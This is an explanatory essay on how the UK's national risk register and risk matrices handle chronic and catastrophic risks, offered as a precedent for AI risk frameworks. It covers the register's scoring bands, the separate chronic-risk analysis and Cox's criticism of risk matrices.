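# National risk registers as a precedent for AI frameworks that list chronic and catastrophic harms together

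## What risk registers are and why they matter to AI policy

A risk register is a list of things that could go wrong for an organisation or a country, with an assessment of each and usually the name of whoever must deal with it. Governments keep registers of national emergencies, and companies keep them for anything from a factory fire to a lawsuit. A single register often covers very different dangers. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), published by the UK government, lists heavy snow, terrorist attacks, the loss of drinking water and a pandemic from an unknown pathogen among the most significant risks.

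Some frameworks for managing AI risk have the same form, listing algorithmic bias beside weapons misuse and loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system that is causing harm). Hiring software that unfairly turns down applicants from some groups does modest harm to many people now. A chatbot that gives someone real help with a biological weapon may never lead to an attack, but an attack could kill a very large number of people. When one framework lists both, those in charge may manage both, or one may take the attention and money the other needs. AI frameworks are only a few years old and offer little evidence on this, but national registers, emergency planning and corporate risk management have been running for much longer.

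### The basic terms

Risk assessment starts with what could go wrong, how likely it is and what harm it would cause (Hallett, 2024, *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry). Most of the terms used in risk registers come from these questions, and a house beside a river can illustrate them.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a river near a house. UK officials use the word only for risks with no malicious cause, and call risks with a malicious cause, such as terrorism, threats. The American phrase "all-hazards" covers both.

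Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen within a stated period, and it rises with the length of that period. If the house has a 1% chance of flooding in any one year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one flood is about 5% over five years and about 26% over a thirty-year mortgage. UK officials look five years ahead for non-malicious risks and two years ahead for malicious ones, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

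Impact is how much harm the event would cause if it happened, from a wet carpet to a family out of its home for a year.

An acute risk is a distinct, time-limited event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood. A chronic risk does its damage over years, as damp does to a house. A house with beams rotted by damp will fare worse in a flood. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes chronic risks as long-term challenges that can also make acute ones more likely or more harmful. The government's examples include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI.

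A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, usually with a low probability in any one year. For the household, an example is a flood that washes the building away. The UK system also gives the word an exact meaning, which is an impact score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A national power outage has that score and a low likelihood.

"Catastrophic" describes size, while "acute" and "chronic" describe timing, so a chronic risk can also be catastrophic. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords select committee report on UK risk planning, noted that definitions of extreme risk include slow changes such as growing antimicrobial resistance and the collapse of ice sheets. AI risks can be chronic, acute or a mix of both. Biased hiring is a chronic harm. A biological attack would be an acute event, but the spread of capable AI systems might gradually raise its likelihood for years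 beforehand.

### Three precedents

The British system grew out of a review of emergency planning that followed floods and fuel shortages in 2000, then foot and mouth disease and the attacks of 11 September in 2001, according to *National Resilience*, a short account from Gwent Prepared, a local emergency partnership in Wales. The government set up a Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office in 2001, and Parliament passed the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which placed duties on councils, emergency services and other local responders. Officials have produced a national risk assessment since 2005. Its purpose is to "optimally allocate limited resources", according to Tesh (2013) in *All-hazards national risk assessment for country risk management*, a presentation on the UK system. In 2019 the secretariat merged this assessment with a longer-range one to form a single National Security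 Risk Assessment (NSRA), which is classified. The public version, the National Risk Register (NRR), dates from 2008, when the Cabinet Office published the *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2008). It fulfilled a promise in the National Security Strategy and was a first step towards advising people and businesses on how to prepare. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and contains 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. Other countries also assess risks nationally, and the OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) covered the practice in twenty member countries.

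American all-hazards planning starts from capabilities more than from a list of risks. President Jimmy Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 by merging offices that had separately handled civil defence against nuclear attack, disaster relief, fire prevention and flood insurance. The reasoning was that much of the work is the same whatever the cause, since people need warning, shelter and medical care whether the disaster is an earthquake or a bomb. After the 2001 attacks, Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, which brought together 22 agencies, but planning still followed this principle. The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* describes the current system, in which a National Preparedness Goal sets out 32 core capabilities for preventing, withstanding and recovering from disasters of every kind.

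Enterprise risk management (ERM) is an organisation's single process for identifying, ranking and managing all its risks. Before ERM, companies often left each kind of risk to its own specialists. A treasurer watched interest rates, an insurance manager worried about fires, and the board had no easy way to compare the two risks. Two standards shaped ERM. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of American accounting and auditing bodies formed in 1985 to combat fraudulent financial reporting, issued an ERM framework in 2004 and revised it in 2017. The International Organization for Standardization issued ISO 31000, a shorter set of guidelines for organisations of any kind, in 2009 and revised it in 2018. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and COSO also ties risk to the organisation's objectives. National registers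 differ because a government answers for harm to its whole population, whereas a company may score a disaster by how much it would harm the company. If an AI developer's product helped someone carry out a biological attack, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

### What a shared list might do

Without a single list of risks, officials tend to work on the dangers that belong to their own department or that alarm them. *National Risk Assessments*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, presents all-hazards assessments as a way to coordinate policing, disaster management and industrial safety, which governments had kept separate. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, suggested to the Covid-19 Inquiry that government had spent unequal amounts of time and resources on threats and hazards because malicious threats could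 seem more alarming and easier to prevent. Part of her job was to make sure that departments gave hazards enough attention. An official in that position can cite a common list when asking departments to do this. But the list had evidently not solved the problem by itself, since the UK had kept one for more than a decade when she took the post.

A shared list should also make trade-offs visible. Tesh quoted the OECD's argument that, without a national assessment, senior policymakers may struggle to compare the benefits of reducing different risks. A minister who funds flood walls but not a vaccine stockpile can at least see both risks listed together. If the list is public, a parliament or an auditor can too.

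Risk registers also help governments plan capabilities that serve many kinds of emergency. *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (Hargreaves, 2023), the evidence of the director of the UK government's crisis unit, describes the NSRA as primarily a tool for understanding the consequences that many emergencies share. Officials plan for a given number of casualties, or for a given loss of transport or health services, instead of writing a separate plan for every cause. This approach partly carries over to AI. Incident logs, controls on who can use a model and the ability to withdraw it quickly help with both biased hiring and weapons misuse. Testing is harder to share, because a check on hiring decisions needs statistics on how different groups of applicants fare, while a check on biological weapons needs specialist biologists and secure handling of what they find.

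Sceptics expect familiar harms to take priority over rare, catastrophic ones. The House of Lords committee, which heard 85 witnesses and had access to a restricted version of the NSRA, found that the UK process was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks. It also found that government had a "traditional disincentive to invest" against them, even though prevention costs much less than response. A flood wall may prove useful within a few winters, while pandemic preparation may show no benefit during a minister's whole career. Hallett made much the same point about politicians being tempted to deal with immediate problems.

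These findings are stronger evidence that rare risks were neglected than that routine risks crowded them out. The committee examined one country's system in the middle of a pandemic, when its failings were obvious, and had no comparison with a government that kept rare and routine risks on separate lists. Such a government might neglect rare disasters just as badly. Risks can crowd each other out only if they draw on the same budget, staff or board time. The UK assigns each national risk to a department or agency, which Hargreaves calls its risk owner, so two risks on the list may compete only when the Treasury sets budgets or ministers decide what to discuss. In a small AI company with one safety team, all the risks on the list compete for the same staff hours.

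It is also unclear which kind of harm would crowd out the other in a shared list. Hammond's evidence suggests that frightening risks attract attention. If that holds for AI, a weapons scenario would draw effort away from biased hiring. The Lords' evidence suggests that rare risks lose out when money is short. Both may be true, since officials could discuss frightening risks more while still spending more on familiar ones.

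Another worry is that people may assume a risk is under control because the register gives it a score and a named owner. The Lords committee warned that the UK's method of scoring likelihood and impact could mislead and produce "a false sense of confidence", particularly about which risks deserved priority. If that is right, a poor register could be worse than none for some risks, because people would be less likely to ask what anyone was doing about them.

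### Recognition, ranking, spending and readiness

Much of this disagreement comes from treating "managed" as a single condition. A register might change four separate things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Step | What changes | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | An organisation accepts that a risk exists and is its concern | An entry on the register, with an owner |
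| Ranking | Decision-makers place the risk above or below others | A score or order of priority that they actually consult |
| Spending | Money, staff or time moves towards the risk | Budgets and posts, compared with those before |
| Readiness | The organisation can prevent the event or cope with it | Exercises, tests and performance in real events |

Tesh drew the UK planning cycle in a similar way, with officials identifying risks, assessing them, building capability and then evaluating the results. Such diagrams show the intended process, which in practice can fail at any step.

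A government can recognise AI as a risk without ranking it against other risks. The UK government names AI as a chronic risk, but it assesses chronic risks by a separate method, so AI itself has no position on the matrix that compares risks such as floods and power cuts. Acute events that AI can make worse, such as cyber attacks, do appear there. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page. This is good evidence that the government recognises the risk, but it does not establish how ministers weigh loss of control against a pandemic.

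Recording a risk does not guarantee funding to address it either. In 2018–19 the risk register of Northern Ireland's Department of Health listed the risk that the health and social care sector would be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. The entry was accurate and specific, but the department took too little action, and Hallett was told this was because it lacked the resources.

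The link between ranking and spending is also weak in the United States. An official at the Department of Homeland Security told the OECD that the department lacked robust processes for turning risk assessments into priorities and budgets. By this account, the attention of senior leaders drove action. The department drew up recommendations after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line. They became a high priority after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the department then carried them out. This is one official's view of one department, but it illustrates a general difficulty: when spending on a risk rises after the risk joins a register, the cause may be the register or events in the news.

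A country may rank a risk highly and prepare for it, yet still not be ready. UK assessments described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 onwards, yet Hallett found that the UK was "ill prepared" when a coronavirus arrived. Readiness is also the hardest of the four to observe, especially for rare events. Floods test a country's defences every few winters, but it may go decades without a severe pandemic, and in the meantime it can judge its readiness only from exercises, stock counts and self-assessment.

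Governments can prepare for emergencies without first listing them on a register. All-hazards planners hope to be ready for events that nobody has listed, and the UK government maintains stockpiles and expert response teams for use whatever the cause of an emergency. If those capabilities are real, a country may cope well with a danger that never appeared on its register.

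## How the UK chooses national risks and separates chronic from acute ones

Officials choose emergencies for the UK's register that are varied enough to help them plan for consequences that different emergencies have in common, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023). The register has never covered every national danger. Such a list suits sudden events better than slow ones, and the government has assessed the two separately since 2022.

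### How a risk gets onto the list

Officials consult people in departments, the devolved governments, universities and industry about which risks belong in the NSRA. Each proposed risk must then meet a threshold. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which drew on a review of the method, in 2019 an event had to be plausible within two years and able to cause significant harm and disruption in the UK or to its interests abroad. By 2023 it had to have a substantial effect on safety, security or critical systems at a national level. The loss of drinking water is on the current register, but a burst main that leaves one street without water would not meet the 2023 threshold.

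Each risk belongs to a lead government department, normally the one that deals with the subject from day to day, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026). The department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a loss of water supply, it would have to decide how many people are cut off and for how long. The department then estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do, including deaths, lost working hours, public outrage and damage to foreign relations. Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they consider the attackers' intent and capability and how vulnerable the targets are.

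The same department usually also leads the planning and the response. This gives the work to people who know the sector, but it also lets a department judge how serious its own problems are. Outside experts are the main check on this. The UK Government (2025) said in its Resilience Action Plan that eight standing panels of academic, technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, now challenge the assessments. One panel considers only how emergencies affect vulnerable people. Experts can question the evidence and point out inconsistent scores, but the department remains responsible for the assessment.

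A reassessment can change a risk's rating substantially. The 2023 matrix put the loss of drinking water in the lowest of five impact bands, and the 2026 matrix puts it in the highest. The UK government's guide to the new edition explains that further analysis indicated much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected. Britain's water network presumably changed much less in those three years than the estimate did, so a low score may mean only that nobody has yet studied the consequences closely.

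Officials used to redo the whole assessment about every two years. They now update it several times a year and reassess a risk when new evidence justifies it. The 2023 edition of the public register was the first to share the structure, content and method of the classified assessment. The government still withholds some details for security or commercial reasons. It also groups some of the most sensitive risks and plots each group's average score, so readers of the public matrix cannot tell whether one type of attack scores far above the others in its group.

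### What the 2026 register contains

The 2026 edition lists 95 risks, of which 87 are standalone. A risk can have more than one scenario if different versions of it would need different plans, as with flooding from the sea, rivers and surface water.

Officials give a pandemic the highest impact score, catastrophic, and a 5–25% chance within five years, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. The loss of drinking water has the same impact and likelihood scores. The 2023 matrix put an earthquake and an insolvency affecting fuel supply in the lowest impact band, and a ship blocking a major port one band higher, with a likelihood below 0.2%. Even these are national events, and a car crash or a house fire would not qualify. The register's least serious entries are therefore still far from the everyday harms that an AI framework might list under bias.

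Several of the new entries in 2026 followed real events. Officials added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and a cyber attack on water infrastructure after reports of attacks on the sector. They also revised the scenario for a national power outage after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from events makes the list more accurate, but officials have no such prompt for dangers that have never happened. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that impact is easier to assess for events in recent memory, and it recommended that the government build dedicated capacity to spot emerging risks.

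### From one list to two

In 2019, officials merged two assessments into the NSRA and dropped the longer time horizon that one of the assessments had used. The NSRA covered events that could plausibly happen within two years, and officials scored the chance of each one happening within the next year. It also included some slow-moving problems, which departments had to describe as if they were events.

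The results in the 2020 public register were odd. Antimicrobial resistance, which was not on the 2017 matrix, appeared in the third of five impact bands, which corresponded roughly to 41 to 200 deaths. In its 2023 register, the UK Government estimated that resistance kills 7,600 people in the UK each year. The 2020 matrix also had three entries for serious and organised crime, all in the second-lowest band, which corresponded to economic damage of £10 million to £100 million. The government later estimated that such crime cost at least £37 billion a year.

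These comparisons are loose because the government warned readers not to treat the guide figures as strict criteria, and each overall score combined several kinds of harm. But the gaps are so large that the scores probably covered limited episodes and missed most of the continuing damage.

The 38 risks on the 2020 matrix did not include climate change, although they did include floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and wildfires, several of which climate change makes worse. Climate change evidently featured in earlier editions in some other form, because the 2023 register lists it among the chronic risks "previously found" in them.

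In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the 2019 method. The academy consulted more than 130 people and organisations that produced or used the assessment, and prepared 17 case studies of how other organisations handle risk. Some users thought the process too complex and likened it to "comparing apples and oranges". Chronic risks confused local planners in particular. Departments also found it hard to write a useful worst-case scenario for a problem that is not an event, or to put a number on its impact.

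The academy made 13 recommendations, including that the NSRA should focus on acute risks while a "separate but linked process" assessed chronic ones. It also advised officials to stop prioritising risks mainly by likelihood, because they cannot estimate it with much confidence for many risks. It proposed trying out a matrix that plots impact against preparedness, so that a severe risk with weak preparations would stand out even if it seemed unlikely. The risk's position on the matrix would change as preparations improved.

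The academy later reported that the government had adopted many of its recommendations for the 2021–22 round. Progress on some of the main ones has been uneven:

| Recommendation | What the government has done |
|---|---|
| Assess chronic risks separately, but keep a link | Dropped them from the NSRA in 2022 and published a separate analysis in July 2025 |
| Reassess each risk when it needs it | Replaced the two-year cycle with rolling updates |
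| Bring in more outside experts | Set up review groups for the 2022 assessment and later the eight standing panels |
| Explore several scenarios for each risk | Used more than one for some risks; a review of method is considering multiple scenarios, with changes due from 2027 |
| Plot impact against preparedness | Began work on a pilot, according to the academy |

The academy was one of several influences on these changes. The government also cited the House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks, and the pandemic had given it strong reasons to act.

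Officials finished the first NSRA to exclude chronic risks in autumn 2022, and the public register followed in August 2023. The government said it left them out to make the list more usable for emergency planners. A council cannot rehearse for the gradual loss of effective antibiotics the way it can rehearse a flood evacuation. In the same round, officials extended the horizon for accidents and natural hazards to five years.

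The government promised a new process for chronic risks, and the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* reported in January 2025 that one was in place. The first public *Chronic Risks Analysis* came out on 8 July 2025. By then, antimicrobial resistance had been off the public matrix for nearly two years. The 2023 register described it briefly, but no published assessment had replaced its old score.

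### How officials assess chronic risks

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists 26 risks under seven themes, such as security, the environment and the economy. The risks include climate change, skills shortages, changes in the age of the population and the impacts of AI. The analysis has a chapter on each risk except end-to-end encryption, which remains "under review".

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed the method together. For each risk, officials gather published evidence on where it stands now and ask experts inside and outside government to challenge that evidence. They then consider how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or holding workshops where none exist. Finally, they map which chronic and acute risks are most likely to affect one another and use the map to build harder scenarios that policymakers can test their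 plans against.

None of these steps produces a probability. The government says chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". A probability describes the chance that a defined event will happen within a defined period, but a chronic risk such as antimicrobial resistance is already killing people. The chance that it will kill more people in the next five years is effectively 100%, which does not help anyone decide what to do. It would be more useful to know how fast resistance is spreading, what drives it and which other dangers it makes worse. Officials could define an event by setting an arbitrary threshold, such as deaths from resistance doubling in a year, but then an 80% rise would not count.

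This is a good argument against giving chronic risks a likelihood score, but a weaker one against ranking them. The government already publishes estimates of deaths from antimicrobial resistance and the cost of organised crime. It could compare chronic risks by how much harm they do each year, whether that harm is growing and how much harm delay would add. Some comparisons would be very rough, because the harm done by weaker international institutions, for example, is hard to measure. But officials already score attacks that have never happened and publish those scores with a confidence rating.

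The analysis also includes an exercise for businesses and other organisations. A group picks several chronic risks, writes a scenario in which they combine, and traces the consequences from one year to twenty or more years ahead. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design more effective ransomware while a shortage of skilled staff leaves firms unable to defend themselves. The group then chooses its three most important responses and decides how to measure progress. This could reveal weaknesses that would not show up in a score. But two organisations may reach different conclusions, and ministers cannot combine their answers to decide where national spending should go.

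### Connecting chronic risks to emergencies

When the government responded to the first report of the Covid-19 Inquiry, the Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the separation of chronic and acute risks as "an important change". But its trustee Paul Taylor added that the interaction between the two assessments "remains crucial". Floods and climate change now appear in different documents, so a department could plan for floods using past rainfall without consulting the analysis of chronic risks.

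The UK government's 2026 guide addresses this danger. Whenever officials update the NSRA or the public register, the owners of acute risks must provide evidence of how chronic risks appear in those events, interact with them and make them worse. The wording was softer a few months earlier, in March, when *National Security* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, described policymakers as "encouraged" to identify linked risks.

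In a pandemic, people ill with a virus may also catch a bacterial infection, and more of them will die if antibiotics no longer work. The department responsible for the pandemic entry might respond by raising its estimate of deaths or changing its treatment plans. UKHSA, the government's health security agency, already takes a similar approach in its own assessment, where it treats resistance as a key driver of how badly several other health risks will affect the country.

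Other links are longer and harder to prove. The UK Government's action plan gives the example of competition for critical minerals, which could lead to conflict between states and make an attack on a British ally outside NATO more likely. An owner can describe such a chain in a sentence but would struggle to say how much it should change the likelihood score. If the expert panels accept that sentence as sufficient evidence, the rule may lengthen the assessment without changing any plans.

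The rule also covers only the harm that chronic risks do through emergencies. Most people who die from antimicrobial resistance die in years without a pandemic, so their deaths would not appear in the pandemic entry even if its owner followed the rule fully. The owner may also have little power over the cause. Farmers' use of antibiotics contributes to resistance, but the department that plans for pandemics does not regulate farms.

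### Owners, deadlines and money

The separation clearly helps local emergency planners, who now have a list of events they may have to respond to, without entries that call for a change in national policy. Coverage of chronic risks also improved. Climate change now has its own chapter, and the new method looks decades ahead, compared with two years in the 2019 assessment.

Chronic risks have less clear ownership than risks in the NSRA. The government says it deals with them by changing strategy, operations or policy, but the published method for assessing them does not include naming an owner, setting a target date or estimating a budget. The analysis suggests ways to reduce each risk, but these are examples and "may not represent current government policy". Antimicrobial resistance has a separate five-year national action plan, and the Climate Change Act requires the government to plan for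 adaptation. Demographic change is easier to neglect because it affects health, pensions, housing and immigration, and no single department is the obvious owner.

Chronic risks also have looser deadlines. Officials revise the NSRA several times a year, but the *Chronic Risks Analysis* is a snapshot, with the next edition due before the end of a Parliament that could last until 2029. In July 2025 the government promised guidance to help local planners use the analysis. A year later, the Cabinet Office's progress report described the analysis again but recorded no progress on the guidance. Work on acute risks has also been delayed. An earlier UK Government update said that new expectations for lead departments, including guidance on managing catastrophic risks, were due by the end of 2025, but they are now due in autumn 2026.

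Readiness is harder to check for chronic risks than for acute ones. In its internal National Capabilities Assessment, the government tests 23 response capabilities against planning assumptions based on reasonable worst-case scenarios. Chronic risks have no such scenarios, so the government can use the assessment to test readiness for their effects only when those effects contribute to an emergency.

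Funding may follow the same pattern. The government has committed £4.2 billion over three years to flood and coastal defences in England, partly because climate change could raise the number of properties at risk from 6.3 million to 8 million by mid-century. Climate change is a chronic risk, but it attracts this money through an emergency that voters and ministers can easily picture. A chronic risk that does gradual damage without causing floods or blackouts has no such route to funding. There is little evidence that its place on a register would make much difference either way, since the government has paid for flood defences for many reasons, including recent floods.

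The shared list did not serve chronic risks well either. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of the 2021 Lords committee called the system "completely deficient in assessing and planning for chronic or long-term risks". The committee had examined the system while chronic risks were still on the shared list, so separating them cannot have caused the neglect it found. Antimicrobial resistance could either be given a misleading score alongside acute risks or be described more fully without a score.

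Early signs suggest that organisations use the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. NHS England's *Risk management* describes how officials compared the top risks held by the health service and its parent department, and also mapped them to the analysis. This is evidence that officials recognise the analysis, and perhaps that it has some influence on their priorities, but not that it affects spending.

In 2026 a second Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, reviewed the whole system in *Are we ready?* and found dozens of committees, strategies and plans for resilience, most of them unconnected. The report criticised national planning in general, but a separate document for chronic risks gives officials one more document to coordinate with the rest. The committee's recommendations included a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a single strategy with measurable objectives,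 according to the UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). Such a minister could give each chronic risk an owner and a review date without having to score its likelihood.

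## How risk matrices compare frequent small harms with rare large ones

The UK plots its acute risks on a risk matrix, a grid that places each risk by a likelihood band and an impact band. The matrix omits chronic risks because officials assess them without assigning a probability. The 2026 matrix has 25 cells and 73 entries, some of which are groups of sensitive risks. To fit a heatwave and a pandemic on one page, officials use scales on which a small step can represent a very large difference. This makes the grid easy to read, but a rare disaster can look much closer in size to an ordinary emergency than it is.

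### The likelihood and impact bands

Officials estimate the chance that a reasonable worst-case scenario will happen at least once within the assessment period, and score it from 1 to 5. The bands for these scores are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Each band covers chances about five times as high as the one before, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). If the bands had equal widths of 20 percentage points, most national emergencies would fall in the lowest one.

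The names of the likelihood bands can be misleading. The 2026 guide labels a 5–25% chance "high", but UK intelligence analysts' standard term for the same range is "highly unlikely". The top band runs from just over 25% to near certainty. The government says it starts this band so low because all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely.

For impact, departments score each scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives sample thresholds for three of the measures:

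| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The small overlaps between casualty bands are in the original. The moderate band seems unchanged in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new edition puts a moderate cyber attack on data centres at up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

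Putting 200 deaths in the same band as a loss of several hundred million pounds means judging how to weigh lives against money. A shared scale requires such judgements, but a reader who sees only the final score may not notice them.

Officials combine the seven scores into one. The published method gives no formula, although the government's 2026 guide explains that the most severe consequences have the most influence on the result. The choice of formula can change how risks rank. Suppose an event scores 5 for human welfare and 1 on each of the other six dimensions. Its average is about 1.6, which rounds to "limited", but its highest score is "catastrophic". An event that scores 3 on every dimension would rank above it by average and below it by highest score.

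The UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) shows how much of this is a choice. The agency uses the national likelihood bands, but it averages its impact scores and starts its catastrophic band for deaths at 5,001. An outbreak that killed 1,500 people would score 5 for deaths on the national scale and 4 on the agency's. The agency acknowledges that its overall scores differ slightly from the national ones even where both use the same scenario.

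Officials also score mainly the harm done within the UK. In 2026 they gave "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" an impact score of 4, one band below the loss of drinking water. This focus is reasonable in a tool for British emergency planners, but a reader could easily mistake the scores for a judgment about which event would be worse for the world.

### Expected deaths from a pandemic

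One way to compare a rare disaster with a frequent harm is to calculate the expected loss, which is the chance of an event in a given year multiplied by the harm it would do. This is the average annual harm over a very long period, and the harm in any single year may be very different.

UK officials had the figures for such a calculation before Covid-19. Hallett recounts that in a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, a senior official put the annual chance of a pandemic at 3% and the deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one pandemic in five years would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, which falls in the 5–25% band. The expected loss is 3% of 750,000, or 22,500 deaths a year.

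By this measure, pandemic flu was about three times as serious as antimicrobial resistance, which was estimated to cause 7,600 deaths a year. But the 22,500 figure wrongly multiplies the 3% chance of any pandemic by the 750,000 deaths from the worst plausible one. The official had based the 3% on three pandemics in the twentieth century. By Hallett's figures, those killed roughly 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in the UK, an average of about 2,700 a year over the century. By that average, antimicrobial resistance is nearly three times as serious as pandemics.

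The historical average has problems too. The population was smaller for most of that century, and a single event accounts for most of the deaths. Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023, and including it raises the hundred-year average by half, to about 4,000 a year.

The estimate of 750,000 deaths also assumed no countermeasures, because their effect would depend on the virus. In the 2019 assessment, officials raised the flu estimate to 820,000 on the same basis. But for a new infectious disease other than flu, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak, and estimated 200 deaths. The gap between the two 2019 estimates therefore reflected different assumptions about the response as well as different diseases.

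Under the current method, likelihood means the chance of the worst-case scenario itself, which should prevent the mismatch in the 2018 briefing. The matrix still shows only one point for most risks, so it leaves out milder, more frequent versions of the same emergency.

### Differences that the matrix conceals

The lower impact bands each cover a limited range. In the band for 41–200 deaths, for example, the worst event is about five times as deadly as the mildest. But the top band has no upper limit, so an accident that kills 1,001 people and a pandemic that kills 820,000 both score 5 for deaths. If officials continued the scale in the same fivefold steps, the accident would stay in band 5, the pandemic would move to band 9, and an event that killed everyone in the country would be in band 11.

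In 2026 a pandemic and the failure of water infrastructure are in the same cell of the matrix. A pandemic would keep demand for health and social care high for several years. In a severe water failure, hundreds of thousands of customers might lose their supply, and officials might consider moving people to other areas. The two risks may deserve similar attention from a hospital manager, who needs a plan for each, but a minister cannot tell from the matrix whether they deserve similar budgets.

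Another distortion arises because officials assess attacks over two years and accidents over five. An attack and an accident that each have a 5% chance over their assessment periods get the same likelihood score, even though the attack has a chance of about 2.5% in each year and the accident about 1%. If the attacker's intentions and abilities stayed the same for five years, the attack's chance over that time would be about 12%. Any attack with a two-year chance between roughly 2% and 5% therefore scores one band lower than it would if officials used five years for everything. Officials could make the two kinds of risk comparable by publishing an annual rate beside each score.

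Each entry is also less certain than its dot on the matrix suggests. On the 2026 matrix, "digital resilience failure" scores 4 for both likelihood and impact. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government's full range runs from a 1% to an over 25% chance, and from moderate to catastrophic impact. The register shows such ranges as lines on each risk's own page, but the combined matrix shows only the central point.

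### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 article by the risk analyst Tony Cox, examines the mathematics of risk matrices. According to a summary by Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends the use of matrices, Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, less than 10% in some cases. They can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, or even rate the smaller risk higher.

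The UK's bands can lead readers to rank a risk with fewer expected deaths above one with more. Suppose a flood has a 6% chance of killing 210 people, and a chemical accident has a 4% chance of killing 1,000. Both score 4 for deaths, but the flood scores 4 for likelihood and the accident scores 3, so anyone reading the grid would put the flood first. The expected deaths are about 13 for the flood and 40 for the accident.

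Cox also found that matrices can do worse than random guesses when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier events are less harmful. For example, a very simple matrix might count a chance above 50% or a loss above £50 million as a high score. It rates risks with one high score "medium" and risks with none "low".

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
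| Frequent and small | 65% | £10 million | Medium | £6.5 million |
| Middling | 40% | £35 million | Low | £14 million |
| Rare and large | 10% | £65 million | Medium | £6.5 million |

The middling risk has more than twice the expected loss of either of the others, yet it has the lowest rating. The matrix therefore does worse than a coin toss, which would rank the middling risk above the frequent one half the time. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's argument, points out that negative correlations between frequency and severity are quite common. A list that includes both biased hiring and AI-enabled weapons attacks is likely to have one.

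The UK's matrix is better designed than this one. Each step up its likelihood and death scales is roughly a fivefold increase, so a risk that is one band less likely but one band more deadly has about the same expected deaths. Adding the two scores therefore gives a rough ranking. Among risks that score from 2 to 4 on both scales, a risk whose total is at least two points higher than another's always has more expected deaths. A one-point difference is less reliable, as with the flood and the accident.

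The rough ranking works reasonably well for ordinary emergencies but fails for the largest disasters because the top impact band has no upper limit. A 0.1% chance of 750,000 deaths has a total score of 6, while a 20% chance of 900 deaths scores 8, even though the expected deaths are 750 and 180 respectively.

Multiplying the scores, as many organisations do, makes the problem worse. A risk with scores of 1 and 5 gets 5, while a risk with two scores of 3 gets 9, even though both pairs add up to 6. The scores are only labels for bands, so multiplying them does not multiply the underlying chances and harms.

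Some planners also group the cells into overall ratings. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which uses the national likelihood bands, has four ratings from low to critical. Cox proposed a modest test called weak consistency, which requires every risk with the top rating to be larger than every risk with the bottom one. Under this test, a cell with no upper limit on impact cannot safely have the bottom rating, however unlikely its events are, because one of them might be enormous.

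### Why planners still use them

Talbot defends matrices as useful in workshops, where people need a result in reasonable time, and for presenting a lot of information at once. A group that has to place a flood and a power cut on the same grid must at least discuss how bad each would be. Talbot also objects that Cox's article used a poor table of consequences and had no proper descriptions of likelihood. Clear definitions would help different people give the same risk the same score. But the UK's thresholds for deaths are clear, and they still put 1,001 deaths and 820,000 deaths in the same band.

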